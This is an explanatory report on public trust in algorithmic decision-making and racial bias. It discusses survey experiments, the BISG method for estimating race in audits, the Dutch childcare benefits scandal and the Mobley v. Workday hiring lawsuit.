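Welfare claimants, who have more at stake in a benefits algorithm than the general public, are more skeptical of it. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain. They asked about wrongful rejections in general, not racial gaps, so their results are evidence about exposure to an algorithm's mistakes, regardless of the claimant's race.

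In the first survey, a representative sample of Americans chose between a public servant, who would take eight weeks to decide a claim, and an AI program that was faster but wrongly rejected more people. On average, they would accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved. Claimants were 5.9 points less willing to let the program decide, on a scale from 0 to 100. A British survey about Universal Credit, a benefit for people with low incomes, found a gap of 5.7 points.

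These gaps are modest, but people outside the group didn't see them. Some participants were asked to predict the other group's answers. In Britain, claimants' guesses about non-claimants were off by less than one point, which could be chance. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept the program by 4.2 points, even though they could earn money for guessing correctly. Knowing a claimant, or having claimed other benefits, didn't noticeably improve their guesses. A government that consults the whole population will mostly hear from non-claimants, who misjudge what claimants would accept.

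In the third survey, 402 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants and non-claimants gave similar weight to wrongful rejections, but claimants gave about half as much weight to speed. This suggests that greater concern about mistakes is not why claimants object. Governments often advertise faster decisions as the main benefit of automation, but speed may do little to win over the people waiting for those decisions.

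### Would an appeal help?

Some of the British participants also learned that claimants could appeal if they felt the program had wrongly rejected them. They believed this, but it had no statistically significant effect on their willingness to let the program decide. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), a summary of the research for the public, describes the appeal option as slightly increasing trust. The published paper doesn't support that claim, because a difference as large as the one it reports would arise by chance about a fifth of the time even if the option had no effect.

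A single imaginary appeal process is a weak test, because people might respond differently to one they had used or had seen work. They do seem to care whether a person is involved in the decision. In *Humans versus machines*, respondents found decisions by a human and an algorithm together as acceptable as decisions by a human alone, and decisions by an algorithm alone less acceptable.

Two registered trials could provide better evidence, though neither focuses on race. In *Algorithmic Inequality, Contestability, and Policy Support*, Pignataro (2026) planned an experiment with 12,000 Italians about an algorithm that allocates public vouchers. One group would read about the risk of unequal errors, a second would also read about explanations, appeals and independent audits, and a third would read about neither. To test whether participants value these safeguards, the experiment would let them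 give up lottery tickets for an explanation or an appeal. Pignataro predicted that information about inequality would reduce support and that safeguards would restore some of it.

In the other trial, *Using Housing Photos to Understand Trust in AI*, Chung, Harari and Wong (2026) planned to ask 600 students about a tool that ranks scholarship applicants by photographs of their homes. They wanted to test how different kinds of mistakes affect trust among students from richer and poorer backgrounds. They finished collecting answers in February 2026. Neither trial's registry entry includes results.

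### Race, party and the meaning of fairness

People who agree that discrimination is wrong can still disagree about what a fair algorithm should do. In *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025) asked 1,975 Americans to choose between two algorithms for loans, insurance or health care. One ignored traits such as race and gender and was more accurate overall, but made more mistakes about a disadvantaged group. The other reduced that gap but was somewhat less accurate overall.

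Each participant made 12 choices, in which the size of the gap and the loss of accuracy varied at random. Overall, they chose the more equal algorithm 53.5% of the time. The estimated chance of choosing it was 66% for Democrats, 54% for independents and 33% for Republicans. It was 66% for Black participants and 54% for White participants.

The loss of accuracy mattered to everyone. Participants chose the more equal algorithm 65% of the time when it was 5 percentage points less accurate, but only 39% of the time when it was 20 points less accurate. Republicans were about evenly divided when the loss was 5 points. The real loss can be smaller still, as it was for the equalized odds model in Broward County, so partisan conflict over some real systems may be milder than the averages suggest.

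In a follow-up, 594 people saw concrete numbers about men and women applying for loans, and the researchers made sure that participants understood the choice. The estimated chance of choosing the more equal algorithm fell from 83% when it was 2 points less accurate to 15% when it was 15 points less accurate. Democrats again favored it much more than Republicans did.

Someone could prefer one system to another while trusting neither, but these preferences still matter for an institution that hopes to regain trust by correcting a biased score. Lima and colleagues' experiments on hiring and bail included a third kind of algorithm, which gave priority to members of groups that had faced discrimination. In hiring, liberals rated it as highly as the algorithm that treated everyone alike, while conservatives rated it as badly as the discriminatory one. In bail decisions, opinions differed by race,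 and White participants viewed it negatively while members of racial minorities viewed it positively.

Lima and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to different beliefs about which groups, if any, society has marginalized. Telling participants that hiring or bail decisions had been unjust did not change their opinions of the algorithm. A separate threshold for Black defendants might therefore increase trust among some people and reduce it among others, even if everyone understood what it did.

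### When the alternative is a prejudiced person

Information about racial disparities can also make an algorithm more attractive, if people blame the disparities on humans. In *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making*, Bigman, Yam and colleagues (2021) asked Americans to imagine being short of breath during the COVID-19 pandemic and choosing between a hospital where a doctor decided which patients got priority and one where an algorithm did.

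Half of the 1,060 participants first read that Black people were 33% of Chicago's population but 72% of its COVID-19 deaths. They also read that the cause was unclear but that there was evidence that White doctors tend to underdiagnose Black patients. The table shows the average preference on a scale from 1 (definitely the doctor) to 5 (definitely the algorithm).

| | Did not read about the disparity | Read about the disparity |
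|---|---|---|
| Black participants | 2.02 | 3.09 |
| White participants | 2.06 | 2.40 |

Both groups clearly preferred the doctor when they weren't given the information. Among participants who were given it, White participants still preferred the doctor, while Black participants were divided about evenly. The experiment shows that distrust of algorithms depends on what people compare them with, which makes Lima and colleagues' explanation for their puzzling result more plausible. It doesn't show that the participants would accept a biased algorithm, because they hadn't learned of any bias in the hospital's algorithm.

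In *Ruled by robots* (2024), more than 60% of participants preferred an algorithm to a human decision-maker, but concern about human bias did not explain the preference, so people may have other reasons for choosing an algorithm.

### What people say and what they do

People might keep using an institution after they stop trusting it. A defendant can't choose a court with a different risk score, and a job applicant may not know that an employer uses one. Even people with a choice don't always act on their doubts. In the earlier hiring experiment, biased advice changed the decisions of some reviewers who said it had not been important to them. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a review of economic experiments since 2020, likewise finds that the evidence doesn't show people simply avoiding algorithms.

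Most studies that look beyond trust measure what people say they would support or do. In *Is It Fair to be Accurate?*, Vancompernolle Vromman, Hericher and colleagues (2026) described employers that chose either an accurate algorithm biased by gender or a fairer, less accurate one. People approved of or condemned the choice, and this affected whether they said they would speak well or badly of the employer. Approval of the fairer algorithm also depended on how much accuracy it lost. Speaking badly of a company does harm it, but people can easily say in a survey that they would do so without following through.

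The consequences for government could be more serious. Dong and colleagues asked British participants how each program would affect their trust in the government. People who were less willing to let the program decide also expected to trust the government less, with a correlation of 0.77 for claimants and 0.84 for non-claimants. The researchers also worry that fear of being falsely accused of fraud might keep people who need benefits from applying. Their surveys didn't test this, and none of the experiments described here followed real applicants, patients or defendants after they learned that a system was biased.

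Real scandals can't easily fill that gap. *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* describes ProPublica's article on COMPAS and the hospital study as prominent cases that drew public attention to bias. But a survey taken after such a case can't show how much people trusted algorithms beforehand, or what they would have thought without hearing of the case.

### Is distrust a mistake?

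Losing trust in a biased system can be the correct response, though companies and governments often treat low trust as an obstacle. Whether losing trust is correct for a particular person depends on how the system treats people like her and what would replace the system.

Suppose 800 White and 200 Black applicants are qualified for jobs at a large company. The table compares its recruiters with two algorithms.

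| | White applicants wrongly rejected | Black applicants wrongly rejected | Total wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 120 (15%) | 60 (30%) | 180 |
| Algorithm A | 80 (10%) | 40 (20%) | 120 |
| Algorithm B | 40 (5%) | 70 (35%) | 110 |

Algorithm A is biased, since it wrongly rejects Black applicants twice as often as White ones. But a Black applicant has a better chance with it than with the recruiters, so she can call it unfair and still prefer it without contradiction. Some Black participants in the hospital experiment may have reasoned in a similar way. Algorithm B makes the fewest mistakes overall, and a White applicant has good reason to welcome it, but a Black applicant should prefer the recruiters. If the company announced only that Algorithm B makes 39% fewer mistakes than its staff, she would still have good reason to distrust it.

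Racial differences in trust therefore don't show that either group is reasoning badly. The same is true of differences between the welfare claimants and other people, because claimants are the ones harmed by a wrongful rejection, which other people only imagine.

Trust is easier to justify when it depends on how the system behaves. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* found that the better a chart helped people understand a biased model, the less they trusted the model. When people understood the chart, making the model fairer raised their trust. A company that chose the explanation that produced the most trust could end up choosing the one that best hid the bias.

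People also respond to things that are weak evidence about bias. In *Artificial fairness?*, participants judged police decisions less biased when the decisions had turned out well, whether or not an algorithm was involved. One success is poor evidence of fairness, because a biased system also gets many cases right. People also find algorithms more acceptable when a person shares the decision, but reviewers often follow biased advice. An institution should therefore check that its reviewers catch mistakes before using human review to reassure the public.

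Distrust can also spread too far. Dong and colleagues cite research showing that people who lose trust in one government agency's AI also lose trust in other agencies' systems. The Dutch child care benefits scandal gave parents good reason to be wary of another fraud score built by the same government from similar records, but it was much weaker evidence about a hospital's sepsis alert. To judge the alert, a patient would need to know how often it misses sepsis in people like her, and how often doctors miss it without the alert.

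## How do disparities come to light, and what happens to the institutions responsible?

A patient who wonders how often a sepsis alert misses people like her usually can't find out. The vendor controls the model, the hospital holds the medical records, and possibly neither has compared the errors by race. In the best-known cases, the disparity became public only because a reporter, a researcher or a regulator obtained records that the people being scored had never seen.

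### Why most disparities stay hidden

ProPublica could audit COMPAS because Florida's open-records law covered the county's scores. Such laws generally don't apply to private lenders or employers, which can withhold their models, as the online loan platform did with its risk score.

People also can't challenge a score they don't know about. Humber, Pappoe and Pantoja-Benavides (2026), in *AI in the Racial Wealth Gap*, interviewed people of color who believed that AI had affected their search for jobs, loans or housing. Most had not known that AI was involved in the decisions and had no way to appeal. More than 80% of US employers use AI tools in hiring, according to surveys cited in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), but few applicants have sued. Experts say this is partly because applicants don't know when an employer has used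 the software.

Even an institution that wants to check its own scores may have no record of anyone's race. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, note that the law sometimes keeps race out of the records and that institutions also omit it to protect privacy. In health care, Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, write that race data are often missing or unreliable, sometimes because someone other than the patient supplied them.

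### Estimating race from a name and an address

Auditors often fill this gap with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines how common a surname is in each racial group with the racial makeup of the person's neighborhood:

Pr(race | surname, place) ∝ Pr(surname | race) × Pr(race | place).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the auditor still has to scale the results to add up to 100%.

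Suppose 0.6% of Black people and 0.2% of White people have a certain surname, and a neighborhood has 3,000 Black and 7,000 White residents. About 18 Black residents and 14 White residents should have the name, so a resident with that name has a 56% chance of being Black (18 of 32). In a neighborhood with 1,000 Black and 9,000 White residents, the expected numbers are 6 and 18, and the chance is 25%. The method assumes that within each racial group, surnames are unrelated to where people live.

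The simplest way to use these estimates is to assign each person to the most likely group. In the first neighborhood, that would label all 32 people Black, including the 14 who are White. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 30% of creditworthy Black applicants and 10% of White ones, a gap of 20 points. Among applicants like these 32, the auditor would find a rate of about 21%, because the group labeled Black includes White applicants. If a fifth of the people labeled White are Black, the rate for that group would be 14%, and the auditor would measure a gap of about 7 points instead of 20.

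Chasalow and colleagues give the general rule. If *a* is the share of people labeled Black who aren't, and *b* is the share of people labeled White who aren't, then within one area

measured gap = true gap × (1 − *a* − *b*).

Here that is 20 × (1 − 0.44 − 0.20), or about 7. The rule holds if a person's name makes no difference to the outcome once race and place are known, and in that case mislabeling always makes a disparity look smaller. The errors can be large. When the researchers assigned every registered voter in Florida to their most likely race, they overestimated the White share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points and underestimated the Black share by 2.2. When they averaged the probabilities instead, their estimates were 1.4 points too low for White voters and 0.8 points too low for Black voters.

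Probabilities are therefore better than labels. An auditor can count the resident with the ambiguous surname as 0.56 of a Black person and 0.44 of a White person. But this can also distort an error rate. In the following example, a model screens 100 Black and 100 White patients for a disease they all have.

| | Black patients | White patients | Black patients, estimated | White patients, estimated |
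|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model misses the disease | 40 | 20 | 34 | 26 |
| Model finds the disease | 60 | 80 | 66 | 74 |
| False negative rate | 40% | 20% | 34% | 26% |

The estimates get the size of each group exactly right, but they shrink the gap from 20 points to 8. The model misses Black patients more often than other patients with the same surname and address. The estimates can't reflect this difference, so they count too few Black people among the patients the model misses and too many among those it doesn't.

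Wastvedt and colleagues derived a formula for the size of this error. Let *F* be the false negative rate for everyone and *F*w the estimated rate for the group. Let *q* be the group's true share of the people who have the disease. Let ε be the average error in the estimated chance of belonging to the group among patients the model missed, and ε′ the average error among those it found. With a large enough sample, the error in the group's false negative rate is

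[(1 − *F*w) × *F* × ε − *F*w × (1 − *F*) × ε′] / *q*.

For Black patients in the example, *F* is 0.30, *F*w is 0.34, *q* is 0.5, ε is −0.10 and ε′ is about 0.043. The formula gives −0.06, the six-point difference between 34% and 40%.

A real auditor doesn't know ε or ε′. Wastvedt and colleagues suggest trying a range of plausible values and reporting the range of results, much as Fogliato and colleagues did for undetected crimes. An auditor who thought ε was between −0.10 and 0 and ε′ was between 0 and 0.043 would report a false negative rate for Black patients of between 34% and 40%.

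Newer methods avoid some of this shrinkage by assuming that the outcome depends on race and place but not on the name itself. That assumption is reasonable for a blood test but less so for hiring, where the name may influence a recruiter or a language model.

BISG has mostly been limited to the United States because it needs official tables showing how common each surname is in each group. Chasalow and colleagues' method replaces the tables with lists of typical names, which a language model can write. It also uses where people with similar names live, because the lists alone would mislead. For example, "Lee" is on the list of Asian surnames, but most Florida voters named Lee are White or Black. The method performed about as well as BISG on US voter records and also worked on Lebanese records of religious sect, so it could make audits possible in countries that don't publish surname tables.

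An audit that estimates people's race can miss a disparity. The company behind VantageScore found no miscalibration when it estimated race from ZIP codes, but researchers later found it using census records. A finding of "no disparity" is weak evidence without an estimate of how large a disparity the method could have missed.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the government held the data that revealed the discrimination. The state pays part of the cost of childcare for about 583,000 households. The tax authority's benefits office paid parents in advance and checked their claims later, so parents owed the money back if it found a problem. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes what followed. Political pressure to stop fraud grew after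 2011, especially when a gang brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

The office used a risk model to choose which applications its staff should examine, and one input was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Researchers at Amnesty International concluded that this gave non-Dutch applicants higher risk scores and amounted to racial profiling (reported in Dutch News, 2021). Citizenship and race overlap enough for a rule about citizenship to fall mainly on particular ethnic groups.

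The office had a reason to check immigration status, because foreigners qualify only if they live in the country legally. But the data protection authority found that the office could have checked it less intrusively. The authority ruled that the office had broken the law by using nationality in the model, by using it to look for organized fraud, and by keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities. It also found the first two practices discriminatory. In 2018, the office still held records of the second nationalities of 1.4 million Dutch citizens, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

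Parents whom the office suspected of fraud sometimes had to repay thousands of euros. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) describes how officials asked them for more evidence but refused to say what was wrong or missing. Nobody outside the office, including journalists and members of parliament, could get meaningful information about the model.

### What the model did and what officials did

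The model selected files for staff to examine. It did not determine whether a parent had committed fraud or how much she owed. To see why this matters, suppose there are 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch parents, and staff find a small mistake in a fifth of the files they examine in each group. A biased model selects 5% of the Dutch parents and 15% of the others. The office demands €10,000 for each mistake, although €500 would cover the overpayment.

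| | Demanded from Dutch parents | Demanded from non-Dutch parents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased model, harsh demands | €100,000 | €300,000 | €400,000 |
| Equal selection, harsh demands | €200,000 | €200,000 | €400,000 |
| Biased model, proportionate demands | €5,000 | €15,000 | €20,000 |

The model affected which parents were harmed, and the rules and their enforcement determined how much harm was done. Selecting 10% of each group would therefore spread the harm evenly without reducing it. Proportionate demands would remove 95% of the harm, but the non-Dutch parents would still suffer three times as much as the Dutch parents.

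The official findings put much of the blame on enforcement. According to the data protection authority's report, the national ombudsman called the office's approach disproportionately harsh in 2017, and a government advisory committee found that the office had deliberately crossed the limits of lawful enforcement. BTW Media reports that a parliamentary inquiry concluded the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. A second inquiry also faulted parliament and the courts.

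Discrimination also came from outside the model. Staff looked up applicants' nationalities when they investigated organized fraud. The tax authority also kept a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, and an audit found that it had focused on people with "a non-Western appearance", according to a news story reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Being on the blacklist raised a parent's score in the benefits model, so officials' prejudice could influence the model's scores.

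### Resignation, fines and compensation

The scandal became public in 2018 and brought down Mark Rutte's government in 2021, although he later formed another. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million over the nationality data. It also fined the finance ministry €3.7 million over the blacklist, as reported in Dutch News' *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022). Such fines do little to punish a ministry because it pays them with public money.

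Compensation has cost about a thousand times as much. The recovery program had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, according to the government's answers to parliament in Vaste commissie voor Financiën's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). Officials had assessed nearly 70,000 parents and recognized 43,753 as victims. Each victim gets at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment is about €40,400. In October 2026, the program's budget was approaching €12 billion and thousands of objections were still open, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. The government hopes to finish by the end of 2027.

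The number of victims is uncertain because the program has made mistakes in both directions. It first turned away 14,805 parents whom it later recognized. But seven sources close to the assessments told the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 parents received compensation wrongly. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarizes the investigation and the finance ministry's reply that nobody can establish the number without reviewing every file again. If the sources are right, at most about 24,000 of the roughly 44,000 recognized parents were victims. The often-quoted figure of nearly 35,000 wrongly accused parents falls between those two numbers. None of these figures measures how many parents the model selected, or how many it would not have selected without the nationality input.

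The state's liability may still grow. In a ruling published on November 25, 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one victim. Three members of parliament have asked the government about the ruling (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

The resignation and the payments show how serious the scandal was, but not how much trust people lost. Ministers can resign over a failure that most voters barely followed, and any poll from early 2021 would also reflect opinions about the pandemic.

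### Mobley v. Workday

Official inquiries have established discrimination in the Dutch case, but nobody has yet proved it in the main American lawsuit about AI hiring tools. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its tools and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' theory that Workday trains its tools on employers' existing workforces, which could reproduce old biases. Workday disputes this.

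Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and the plaintiffs argue that a tool could have inferred his race from it. That is possible, but it doesn't show whether the inference would have helped or hurt him. Several language models tested in 2025 favored graduates with links to Morehouse. Only tests of Workday's own tools could show how they treat such a résumé.

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Judge Rita Lin has rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but has let the plaintiffs argue disparate impact. In May 2025, she provisionally allowed people over 40 to join a collective age claim because the plaintiffs had alleged a single policy of using Workday's AI system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. On June 22, 2026, she ruled that people outside California could sue under that state's law because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters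 there. She also kept a claim that the software penalizes signs of disability, such as gaps in employment, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the proper procedure to add it.

In September, the plaintiffs asked Lin to let them represent a class of applicants, which requires a court to find that the claims have enough in common and that the lawyers are capable. Law360 reported in January that Lin had said the plaintiffs' lawyers seemed to have been "asleep at the wheel."

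Workday argued on November 10 that there is no single policy to judge, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which summarizes the company's two filings. Workday says the case involves three separate features, built by two companies and trained on different data. It says each employer turns these features on, configures them, and makes all the decisions. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of them. It also says its tools consider qualifications and not protected traits. That would matter more to a claim of intentional discrimination than to one of disparate impact, since a tool can produce racial gaps without using race.

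Workday points out that the plaintiffs' sworn statements describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on one of the features and nearly 500 that had not. The results could look this similar even if the features were biased, because most applications fail at any employer. According to the plaintiffs, employers using Workday received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. A tool that cut a Black applicant's chance of an offer from 8% to 6% would do serious harm, yet almost all her applications would fail with or without it. Detecting such an effect requires comparing success rates by race across many similar applicants.

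Lin will hear both sides on March 9, 2027. Her decision will determine whether the applicants can sue together, not whether Workday's tools discriminate.

### Who can still sue over unequal effects

Disparate impact is important in cases like Mobley's because companies rarely write a racial preference into their software. An employer can still defend a practice with unequal results as necessary for the job.

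Federal agencies have largely withdrawn from this kind of enforcement since April 2025, when President Trump ordered them to give it low priority (Executive Order 14281). The order could not repeal the employment statute, so private suits can continue, but applicants must pay for lawyers and statisticians themselves. That is a heavy burden, especially since they may not know that a model scored them.

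### What a scored person can demand

Colorado has moved from preventing bias toward informing the people it might affect. In 2024, it passed a law that required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care and assess its impact. In 2026, it repealed that law and replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Humber and colleagues explain that the new law gives people rights to notice, an explanation, correction and human review after certain important decisions. It no longer requires reasonable care or impact assessments.

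Each of these rights can help an individual, but none of them is likely to reveal a racial disparity.

| Right | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell an applicant that a system was involved | Show how it treats other people |
| Explanation | Reveal a reason, such as a short work history | Show that the reason counts against one group unfairly |
| Correction | Remove another person's debt from a file | Fix an accurate record of unequal policing, or a bad label |
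| Human review | Bring in facts that the model lacked | Guarantee that the reviewer will disagree with a biased score |

A Black patient whom the hospital algorithm passed over could have used all four without discovering anything wrong, because her spending forecast might have been accurate and her file correct. The bias was visible only in a comparison of thousands of patients. An impact assessment could have required such a comparison.

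European data protection law already gives people a right to human intervention when an important decision is fully automated. That right may not help when a model only selects files for staff to review, as in the Dutch benefits office. The EU's AI Act sets broader duties for high-risk systems, but an amendment has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review (July 2026).

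### Exposure, secrecy and redress

The people interviewed for *AI in the Racial Wealth Gap* describe living without these rights. Many didn't know whether an algorithm had screened them, what criteria it had used or how to contest the result, which made them feel powerless. One had a credit score close to 800 and still could not borrow on good terms. Another found housing only after speaking to Black property managers willing to consider more than a credit score. A third, faced with a leasing chatbot called Amy, said, "I don't want Amy, I want a person." The researchers chose people who already believed that AI had affected them, so the interviews can't show how common these experiences are. The interviews also can't confirm that an algorithm, let alone a biased one, caused any particular refusal.

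The Dutch case suggests that people can lose trust before anyone exposes a disparity. Long before the parents could have known that the model used nationality as an input, they knew that the tax office was demanding money and would not explain why. The exposure confirmed a distrust they already had good reason to feel. The rest of the public had never heard of the model, so they could not have distrusted it before the exposure.

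In July 2017, the tax authority told the data protection authority that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019, the head of the benefits office admitted that these statements had been wrong or incomplete. People who learned of this had a further reason to distrust the tax authority and to doubt its later denials, even true ones.

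Redress has also gone badly. By the end of 2025, judges had set the recovery program 17,937 deadlines for deciding cases, and it had missed 14,083 of them. In the British survey of welfare claimants, the promise of an appeal made no clear difference to people's willingness to let a computer program decide. That reaction may be reasonable if the right to appeal is often not honored in practice.

Secrecy and poor redress therefore probably did more damage among the affected parents than the exposure, but the evidence can't show which did more because the same parents experienced both.

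It is also unclear whether audits and disclosure restore trust. In experiments, people trust a fairer model more, but they are comparing models on a page and have not been misled before. The Dutch authorities published their findings, paid the fines and spent billions on compensation. Yet in its annual report for 2023, the data protection authority said that "very little has changed" and that government agencies still widely used discriminatory algorithms, according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). Someone who read that would have little reason to trust those agencies more than before.

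Trust might recover if an institution fixed the problem and let outsiders confirm the fix. This only partly happened with the American hospital algorithm. Five years later, even a researcher who had helped to correct it didn't know whether the company was selling the corrected version.
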